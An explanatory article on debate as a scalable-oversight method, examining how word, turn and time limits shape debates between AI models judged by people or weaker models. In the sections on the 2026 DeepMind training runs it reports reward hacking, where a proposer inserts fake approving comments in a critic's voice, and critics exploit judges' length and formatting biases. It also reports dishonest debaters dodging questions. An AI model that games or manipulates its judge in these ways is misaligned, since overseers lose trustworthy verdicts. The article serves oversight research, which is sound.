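# Word-limited debate for judging technical claims, and how it cuts arguments short

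## Debate as a way to judge claims the judge cannot check alone

In AI safety research, debate is a zero-sum contest in which two sides argue over a claim before a judge. The two sides are usually AI systems, though people sometimes stand in for them. The judge, a person or a weaker model, knows less about the subject than the debaters but gives the verdict. Researchers study debate as one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise systems whose work they can no longer check themselves. Most versions limit the words, turns or minutes each side may use.

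A claim that a program returns the right result for every input can be wrong even after the program has been proved correct and tested. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a binary search, which looks for an item in a sorted list by going to the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Bentley had proved the program correct and then tested it, but the software engineer Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it had a bug nobody had noticed for two decades. Bloch's own version, in the standard Java library, had the same bug for about nine years.

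The program finds the middle of the list by adding the lowest and highest positions still being searched and halving the sum. An ordinary Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items and the target is in the upper half. On its second pass, the program adds 750,000,000 to 1,499,999,999, which exceeds the limit, so it tries to read an item at a negative position.

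A judge who hears only the claim that a program is correct has no good way to check it. Running the program on every possible input is seldom feasible, as Bloch points out, and a proof had already failed to expose the bug. But once someone supplies those two numbers, the judge can confirm the bug with one addition. The hope behind debate is that many hard claims have flaws that are easy to check once someone points them out, and that an opponent who wins by finding the flaw will find it. When the program is correct, the judge's only evidence is that an opponent with every reason to produce a failing input did not produce one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how competent the opponent is.

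### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets up debate as a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a human reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge can simply be told to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing".

The three researchers, then at OpenAI, distinguished three levels of difficulty. People can show a machine how to label a photograph. They cannot show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but they can tell whether it did one. At the hardest level, a person can neither produce an answer nor assess one, because the flaw is too subtle to see unaided. A second system could point out flaws, but its objections may be false, and so may the replies to them. In a debate, the systems keep answering each other until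 they reach a point the judge can decide. Christiano had already been working on ways to break hard questions into easier ones, and Irving described debate as "a variant of that scheme" in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither lists the beaches, the temperatures or the other possible destinations. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost immediately, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

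Debate depends on one assumption, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Their design also lets the agents choose which answers to defend, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. However, the only experiment in their 2018 paper assigned one side the wrong answer, as did many later experiments.

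In that experiment, which used no language, two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they took turns revealing. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest agent and a liar chose the six pixels between them, the honest agent won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to name a false digit in advance; without that commitment, the honest agent's six-pixel win rate fell to 74.4%. This is decent evidence that a few items picked by opponents can inform a judge better than a few picked at random, but weak evidence about arguments in words, because the rules made it impossible to lie about a pixel.

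### Training a model, or reaching a verdict

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train an AI system. One model plays both sides, as in the self-play that produced superhuman Go programs, and the verdict serves as the reward, so training makes the winning behaviour more likely. After training, the model answers questions directly, and nobody needs to hold a debate. People could never read all the practice debates, so the 2018 plan was to train another model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most of the debates.

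Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version of debate at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and the same model, under a different prompt, wrote critiques of them. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

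For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge but no critic. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. This is called judge hacking: the solver wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and held up as training continued. The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

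Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate makes a judge more accurate, without training any models. Across their experiments, 507 people gave verdicts on little-known points of science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns each and a cap of 100 words per turn to keep the readers' attention. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it; choosing at random between the two statements would give 50%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

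Neither of these two kinds of result can be inferred from the other. Verdicts that are right 57.6% of the time give poor protection to someone about to act on one, but they might still be a usable reward over many thousands of games if the errors are scattered, because the true side would come out ahead on average. Systematic errors are far more dangerous in training, since the debaters have thousands of games in which to find them. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics with no word limit soon won almost every game by writing at length, because the judge had a verbosity bias, favouring longer statements whatever their quality.

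### Who speaks, and when

In many recent experiments, one debater, the proposer, offers an answer, and the other, the critic, examines or attacks it. In the binary-search case, the proposer would present the program and argue that the middle position always lies between the lowest and the highest. The critic would reply with the list of 1.5 billion items. Each of these statements is a turn, and one turn by each side makes a round. A rebuttal is a turn that answers what the other side has already said. For example, the proposer might reply that nobody has a list that long. That would be a bad rebuttal, because the claim was about every input and Bloch wrote that arrays of this size had become common at Google.

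Debate in this sense has a judge, unlike another technique of the same name in which several copies of a model discuss a question and vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make this distinction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and test how much the critic contributes. On programming and logic puzzles, adding a critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critics were no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judge also tended to summarise what the critic claimed without checking it, and a counterexample input helps only if the judge works it through.

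Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline in a study where judges answered questions about a short story that only the debaters had read. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and was allowed twice as much text as each debater so that debates and consultancies were the same length. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline. They let their consultant defend its own answer, so their smaller set of successes is stronger evidence for debate than it looks.

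### One disputed step, or the whole transcript

A word limit has quite different effects depending on what the judge has to decide. In some debates, the judge reads and weighs everything. In others, the debaters narrow the dispute to a single step, and the judge rules only on that step.

Counting primes is a clear example of narrowing. Alice says how many primes there are below a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about thirty splits they are arguing over one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some adding and subtracting and one small test, without looking at most of the range.

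The same method works for a computation with many steps. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every intermediate value, and the other points to one value that does not follow from the ones before it. The judge checks only that value. The paper measures how much the judge reads, not how long the transcript is, and by that measure even very hard problems require little reading.

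Claims are harder to debate when the evidence comes in degrees. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine Alice defending a statistical assumption on the ground that most published papers support it. She makes one sub-claim per paper and says that two thirds of the papers are favourable. If in truth no majority is, at least a sixth of all the papers must be mislabelled as favourable. Bob picks at random from the papers Alice marked as favourable and has at least a one in four chance of landing on a false one, so a few repetitions will probably expose the lie. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, one mislabelled paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that so few errors would overturn the argument.

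An argument tree splits a claim into supporting claims, and splits those again until the judge can check the pieces. A narrowing debate follows one branch to the bottom, so Irving and colleagues thought debates could be short. For the same reason, they needed a rule that one demonstrated flaw decides the debate, however many other good points the loser made.

In practice, debaters do not narrow a dispute on their own. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles in free text. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject, and capable judges still could not decide reliably after about an hour. The team then limited each argument to 250 characters, carried one challenged objection into the next round, and based the verdict on the last round. But the limit made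 it hard for debaters to say exactly what they meant, and the dishonest one would later claim to have meant something else.

In a draft research agenda, reproduced in part in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham instead proposed that the judge evaluate one continuous transcript, with no tree and no single crux. They expected this to be less brittle, but to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and others perhaps impossible. In all the experiments by Michael, Carro, Kenton and Elasky and their colleagues, the judge weighs the exchange as a whole. The theorems about what a short debate can resolve apply to debates that narrow to a single point, so they do not directly cover most of the debates people have run.

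### The judge's time

Without a length limit, debaters could show the judge all the evidence, which would defeat the purpose of debate. The stories used by Michael and colleagues ran to about 27,700 characters, and each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn. In about 55 rounds, the debaters could quote the entire story, and the judge could answer the question by reading it. The researchers wanted to know whether debate helps a judge who lacks the time to read the whole story, so they deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round.

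Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that human time is typically one of the most expensive resources in oversight. Training multiplies the time needed by the number of games. Irving and colleagues also wanted to keep statements short because they worried that a very capable system might manipulate the judge through text alone. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, and an attempt spread over many sentences would give the opponent a chance to expose it.

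The drawback of these limits is truncation, the loss of steps, evidence or replies when the allowed words, turns or time run out. The binary-search critic needs only a sentence or two, but if the cap left room for "line 6 can overflow" and not for the numbers, the judge would have only one side's word against the other's. Kenton and colleagues, whose caps ranged from 50 to 150 words, concede that these kept the critic from explaining some points clearly enough, even where more detail might have helped the judge.

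Cutting arguments short also does not always affect the two sides equally. In informal games at OpenAI, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player tended to win. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, mentions that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar. Inventing a detailed lie takes effort, and the slower pace gave the liar time to do it.

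Judges can also cut a debate short themselves. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges decided when to stop, and in 33% of the cases they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. The debaters in those cases had no chance to answer the reasoning that decided the verdict. Because those debates ended there, it is unknown whether another round would have corrected the verdicts.

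## How word, turn and time limits are set

The critic in the binary-search case can make the objection in two sentences: *On a list of 1.5 billion items, the second pass adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. The sum exceeds 2,147,483,647 and wraps to a negative position.* That is 24 words, or 147 characters, which fits within the 250 characters that Barnes and Christiano's team allowed people at OpenAI. But *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) set a minimum of 70 words per turn as well as a maximum, so its software would have rejected the objection as too short. Designers have mostly chosen such limits for practical reasons, and these limits determine which arguments fit.

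### What to count

Most experiments with language models count words, because a word limit is easy to put in a prompt and easy for a reader to picture. But word count is a crude measure for technical claims, since a ten-digit number counts as one word, and so does a line of algebra typed without spaces. A character limit is harder to get around. Michael and colleagues gave their human debaters 750 characters per turn.

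Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token limit can also apply to reasoning that the judge never sees. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe a parallel experiment in which Wells and colleagues limited the debaters' hidden reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's group regards this as an artificial weakening of the model, which could already solve most of the problems before training.

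Time limits work for people who are speaking, and competitive debate and courts rely on them, but they do little to restrain a model that writes a page in seconds. Response time can also reveal which debater is dishonest. In the written debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the dishonest debater often took longer, so the judge saw neither speech until both debaters had submitted theirs.

A designer can also limit the number of points. Under the standard prompt in the 2026 training runs, the critic had to find the single error that changed the final answer, explain it clearly, and stop. This works when one flaw is enough to refute a claim, but a critic with two good objections has to guess which one the judge will follow.

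### Turns, sides and rounds

A cap can apply to each turn, to everything one side writes, or to the whole transcript. Designers usually cap each turn and fix the number of rounds, which also sets the other two totals. A cap on turns prevents either side from writing more than the other can answer in one reply, but it also prevents debaters from saving words for when they need them. The objection *the proof assumes what it sets out to show* takes nine words, and answering it may take a page, but both turns get the same space. A cap per side would let a debater save words for that answer, but it would also let them save most of their words for the end.

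Debaters often leave some of their allowance unused. In the study by Michael and colleagues, two human debaters together wrote 1,319 of the 1,500 characters available per round, and human consultants wrote 1,004 of the 1,500. GPT-4 debaters wrote 1,188 characters per round but quoted only 127 characters of new material from the story, out of 500 allowed, while people quoted 362. The cap on quotations clearly did not stop GPT-4 from giving the judge more evidence.

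The small charge that Michael and colleagues made for each extra round was part of a scoring formula. If *p* is the probability the judge finally gives the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who has no idea of the answer and stops immediately puts 50% on each side and scores −1. If a judge already puts 80% on the correct answer, another round makes up for its penalty if it raises that to about 83%. The researchers did not penalize the debaters for length, because a debater who expected to lose might make a worse argument to finish sooner.

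Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and human consultancies 4.0. Judges scored an average of −0.89 in human debates, and between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancies, GPT-4 debates and GPT-4 consultancies. In those last three settings, the average score was worse than judges would have got by tossing a coin at the start. These results look worse than the accuracy figures because the scoring also penalizes the judge's time and confident mistakes.

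### What the limit leaves out

Debaters in recent experiments usually reason in private before writing for the judge. They do so in the work by Khan and colleagues, in the 2026 training runs, and in an earlier Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The word limit therefore restricts what the judge reads, but not how much reasoning goes into it. When Khan and colleagues added a private scratchpad to their prompts, debaters became noticeably more persuasive at the same visible length.

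Quotations usually count toward the limit. Khan and colleagues asked their debaters for about 100 words and warned them that a short paragraph with one quotation would take up that much. A debater who needs two passages to prove a point has to quote briefly or leave the second for a later turn. Michael and colleagues counted quotations toward the 750-character limit and also capped them separately.

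In the 2026 runs, Kenton and colleagues capped critiques and rebuttals but not the first solution. This makes sense for mathematics, because a solution with missing steps is hard for anyone to check, while a critic may only need to point to one bad step. In one test they also turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it would be unlikely to solve the problems alone.

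### Three rounds of 150 words

Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Soon afterwards, Khan and colleagues found a large advantage, and several later teams borrowed their prompts and rules. Khan and colleagues used models from 2023, so their figures are dated, but their design is still worth describing.

The questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the stories, but the judge could not. Every reader with unlimited time had answered the questions correctly, compared with fewer than half of those given 45 seconds. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. They wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with prompts to open in the first, criticise in the second and rebut in the third. Each turn was limited to 150 words,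 so each debater had 450 words and the transcript could not exceed 900. A consultant had three turns of 300 words, for the same maximum of 900.

People and models rarely hit a word count exactly, so the researchers accepted drafts within a range. The prompt asked debaters for 100 words, and the software rejected any draft shorter than 70 or longer than 150. For consultants, the target was 200 words and the bounds were 140 and 300. In the main experiment, each turn needed 16 acceptable drafts, so the debater produced 48. Another model call then picked the one most likely to persuade the judge (best-of-N sampling). If too few drafts met the bounds, the software filled the remaining places with rejected drafts, shortening any that were too long and marking the cut. When the cut fell inside a quotation, the software closed the quotation so it could still check the remaining words against the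 story.

If a draft is over the limit, rejecting it means the debater can try again with a shorter argument that is complete, whereas cutting it off always removes the end, where the conclusion or the decisive quotation may be.

The researchers chose the bounds of 100, 70 and 150 after looking at how closely the models of the time kept to a requested length. Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot by 70 words, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed closer to the target. The researchers did not base the numbers on how long an argument about a story needs to be, and there is even less reason to expect them to suit an argument about a program.

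With these rules, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the figures were 76% for debate, 54% for consultancy and 48% for the question and answers alone. The human results come from 21 people who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Letting the human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy.

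The finding in the paper's title comes from a comparison of twenty debaters of varying skill. The better the debaters were at winning, the more often the judge reached the right answer, whereas better consultants made the judge less accurate. There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The debaters' training had made them reluctant to lie, and those arguing for the wrong answer often conceded until the researchers reworked the prompts. The judge also had quotations that software had checked word for word. In earlier trials, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, with no text hidden from the judge. Accuracy was lower with debate than without it on nearly all of ten benchmarks.

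Khan and colleagues limited words so that judges would see equal amounts of text in debate and consultancy, and because they had noticed that model judges favoured longer arguments. When a second model criticised each draft and the debater revised it, the revised arguments won more often but were also longer, so it was unclear whether the revision or the added length explained the wins. The researchers then ran a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and those told to write more earned higher ratings. A cap reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since a 150-word turn is still more than twice as long as a 70-word one.

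Model judges had other biases that a word limit does not address. They favoured answers in a particular position, so the researchers had them judge every debate twice, with the order swapped. They were also overconfident and tended to believe quotations that the software had marked as unverified. A stricter prompt corrected much of their trust in unverified quotations.

The case for short turns was weaker for human judges. The researchers surveyed their judges before enforcing any word limit, and 16 replied. Longer arguments were easier to judge for 56% of them, while 38% saw no difference. In the same survey, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. The researchers then tried turns of 80 to 110 words and 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92% across all the versions they tried with people. This is weak evidence that length mattered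 little, because the versions also varied in models and prompts, and each used different questions.

The researchers kept debates to three rounds because that was the fewest that allowed an attack and a defence, and because fixing the number kept human judges from stopping too early. Accuracy also had little to do with this choice. In tests of up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same in later rounds, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second.

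It is unclear why extra rounds failed to help. Khan and colleagues suggest that the wrong side becomes more persuasive as the debate continues. However, when GPT-4-Turbo rated individual arguments for persuasiveness, its ratings of the wrong side fell from round to round and those of the right side rose, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) suggest instead that the opening statements may already settle these questions. They also point out that judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If they are right, these stories are a poor test of what is lost by stopping a debate early, because the replies mattered little.

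### Limits in other experiments

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues adopted the 150-word limit and the three rounds for nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and image questions. It relied on the prompt alone to enforce the limit, as did Carro and colleagues with a limit of 100 words. An instruction is easy to add, but unless someone also rejects overlong turns, one debater can get more room than the other, as happened when Claude 2.1 exceeded the limit.

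For training, a natural alternative to a hard limit is a penalty. In the 2026 runs, Kenton and colleagues reduced the debater's reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. Each of the judge's eight votes was worth 0.125 to the critic, so the critic gained from writing a few extra words if they won a vote and the penalty was less than 0.125.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave each debater only two turns, an opening and a follow-up. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so each could use the follow-up to attack the other's opening but had no turn left to answer the other's attack.

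| Study | Year | Limit on debaters | Comparison condition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | 750 characters per turn, at most 250 of them quoted; judge ends the debate | Consultant: 1,500 characters, at most 500 quoted | Fixed ceiling; judge pays for extra rounds |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | Three turns of up to 150 words | Consultant: three turns of up to 300 words | Prompt, rejection of drafts, cutting off as a fallback |
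| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | Three turns of up to 150 words | Consultant: three turns of up to 150 words | Prompt |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 2024 | Two turns | Consultant: two turns | Fixed number of turns |
| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | Three turns of up to 100 words | Consultant: three turns | Prompt |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2026 | Critiques and rebuttals of up to 50, 100 or 150 words; first solution exempt | Solver with no critic | Prompt and reward penalty |

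### Equal totals and unequal needs

If a debate contains twice as much text as a consultancy, the judge may do better simply because there is more to read. To rule this out, Khan and colleagues doubled the consultant's allowance in a preliminary experiment, and debate still did better. Equal totals also make the comparison fair on reading time.

Word limits cannot make a comparison between debate and consultancy fair in every way. If each format gets 900 words in total, the consultant can use all 900 to argue for one answer, while each debater has only 450. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues gave every adviser 450 words, so judges could see 900 words in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy. Debate beat consultancy in that study, but the extra text is probably not the main reason, because cutting both formats from three turns to one made no significant difference.

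Equal limits do not guarantee equal transcripts either. Michael and colleagues allowed 1,500 characters per round in both formats, but judges decided when to stop. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average use per round gives about 3,600 characters for a human debate and 4,000 for a human consultancy. Consultants also quoted more of the story, about 5.8% compared with 3.5% in debates. Showing judges more of the story therefore cannot explain debate's higher accuracy in that study.

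Even when debate and consultancy are matched exactly on length, debate's advantage could come from rebuttals or just from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Arnesen and colleagues separated the two with a baseline they called double consultancy. One consultant wrote two speeches for each answer without seeing any opposing argument, and the judge read all four together, the same number as in a debate. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so on these story questions, most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. Replies still seem to matter for training, because judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as debaters learned to win, while double consultancy showed no such improvement as consultants became more persuasive.

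An equal word limit is fair to both debaters only if their arguments need about the same space. The critic of Bloch's program needs 24 words. A proposer defending a correct program has to show that it works on every possible list, and that may not fit into 150 words, or even 450. If it doesn't fit, the judge sees an incomplete defence and cannot tell whether the rest exists. A verdict against the proposer may then mean either that the program is wrong or that the proposer ran out of room.

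The story experiments give some idea of how often this might matter. Khan and colleagues found that, of the debates human judges got wrong, 26% involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14% involved one that the story only implied. They do not attribute these errors to the word limit, but the honest debater plausibly had more to explain in such cases. Much more often, the honest debater chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. A higher word limit might have made room for better quotations, but the debater would still have had to find them.

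One way to check for this confound is to run the same questions under several word caps and see whether the honest side wins more often as the cap rises. The 2026 training runs come closest to this, and Kenton and colleagues report similar training behaviour and peak accuracy with 50, 100 and 150 words, though with only one run at each setting under the standard prompt. In that design, the solver had unlimited space for the first solution and the critic usually needed to show just one error, so a tight cap should do relatively little harm. A tight cap would probably do more harm where the honest side needs to make the longer argument, but neither Kenton and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues selected questions for that.

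## Word limits and judges who favour length

Kenton and colleagues added word limits to Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs because the critic had learned to exploit the judge's verbosity bias. Saving the judge's time was at most a minor reason. Whether other debates need a cap for the same reason depends on how strong the bias is in other judges and whether another remedy would have worked as well.

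### How strong the bias is

Recent measurements disagree, even about the same model. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models judge 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers that human experts had also compared. They correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the verdict. No judge's correlation was above 0.011, and a correlation near 0 means that longer answers won about as often as shorter ones. They conclude that the bias toward longer answers, which looked large in 2023, is now small, at least with the one set of instructions they gave their judges.

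Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept the content fixed instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding any facts, and five models compared each long version with the original. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter versions, at −0.12.

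Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.0009 in the test by Norman and colleagues and +0.24 in Soumik's. Both figures can be right, because the tests measure different things. The first is a correlation across ordinary chatbot answers, which differ in many ways besides length, so it cannot separate the effect of padding from other reasons a long answer deserved to win or lose. Soumik's score measures how much extra words affect the verdict when they add nothing, which is closer to what matters in a debate. But Soumik's test used only 50 pairs, and a single model wrote all the padding.

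Longer answers are also often better, and a word limit removes information along with padding. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses another measure of length bias, the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. A judge that was right in 85% of debates where the honest side wrote more, and in 65% of those where it wrote less, would have a length bias of 0.20. This is probably the most useful measure for debate, because it shows how much length affects whether the verdict is correct.

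### How training finds the bias

None of these tests used text written to exploit the judge, which training can produce. In training, the critic writes several critiques of the same solution, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring critiques more likely. If longer critiques score higher slightly more often, the average critique gets longer, and the next batch includes some that are longer still. A bias too small to notice in ordinary use could eventually determine most verdicts.

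Tricks of this kind also carry over easily from one question to the next. When Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their training with only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for true answers received much less reward on new problems, while the drop was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a judge makes much the same errors on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. Writing more, for example, requires no mathematics.

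### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training and half for testing. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the run.

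The judge had to decide only whether the proposer's final answer was correct. If *v* of its eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer's reward was *v*/8. Leaving aside penalties for bad formatting, the critic's reward was

(1 − *v*/8) − λ × max(0, *w* − *L*),

where *w* is the number of words in the critique, *L* is the limit, and λ is the charge for each excess word. The researchers do not publish λ. Suppose it is 0.005 and the limit is 100. A critic that writes 130 words and wins five votes gets 0.625 − 0.15 = 0.475. If it had stopped at 100 words and won only four votes, it would have got 0.5. At this rate, an extra vote pays for up to 25 extra words.

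Below the limit, words are free, so a critic facing a judge with verbosity bias still does best to use its full allowance.

To see whether the judge was getting worse, the researchers compared its verdicts with the answer key. Plain accuracy can mislead here, because a judge that accepts everything looks good when most solutions are right. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

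MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. Take 100 solutions, of which 75 are right. A judge that accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a coefficient of 0.47. A judge that accepts 70 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones is 75% accurate but has a coefficient of 0.19. The researchers count a falling coefficient as judge hacking.

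### What the proposer learned without a critic

When nobody opposed the proposer, the coefficient fell steadily. The proposer learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions had these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

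In an example published by Kenton and colleagues, a boss puts nine letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. Any subset of the first seven letters could then be left under it, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The solution continues with several paragraphs of approval, including "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in this run. The judge accepted 128 as the answer.

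The right answer is 704. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all the subsets gives 704. A critic could have refuted the solution by writing *Letter 9 may have been typed before lunch*, which is within every word limit in the study.

The researchers also had the proposer write numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than without this format and then fell faster, so shorter pieces were not enough for a judge who had no opponent's objections to read. The researchers speculate that the formatting took capacity away from the mathematics. Letting the judge choose between two solutions didn't help either, because the proposer hacked that judge even faster.

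### Results with a word-limited critic

The coefficient stayed stable for much longer with a critic under a word limit. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so the critic's improvement from 72.6% to 74.7% recovered about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts and training on true answers.

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. This estimate is overconfident, as they acknowledge, because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The comparison uses four runs with a critic, three without one, and a single run on true answers.

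The debate runs also trained more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. Slower learning could explain some of the apparent stability, since a proposer that learns more slowly would probably take longer to learn to hack the judge. It explains the higher peak less convincingly.

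Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. The default prompt instructed it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while an alternative prompt instructed it never to suggest that a solution was correct. Training led to the same behaviour with both, because the reward favoured winning votes under either prompt. The critic pointed to steps the proposer had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

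Some of the critiques were good. In one problem, two expressions in *x*, *y* and *z* add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer worked out that the first expression cannot be less than about 3.62, and assumed that it could reach that value. The critic correctly replied, in about 70 words under a limit of 100, that it could not, because a cubic equation that needs three positive roots would have only one. The judge checked the cubic at far greater length than the critic had explained it, and ruled against the proposer. The limit did no harm here because the judge could do the working that the critic had left out.

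At 150 words, critics became more aggressive. They used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say that critics also wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Kenton and colleagues call this apparent judge hacking, so the word limits evidently reduced critics' hacking but did not end it.

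Formatting, which a word limit doesn't restrict, may sway judges even more than length does. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bold type. Preference scores for the formatted version were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well above their scores for length. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

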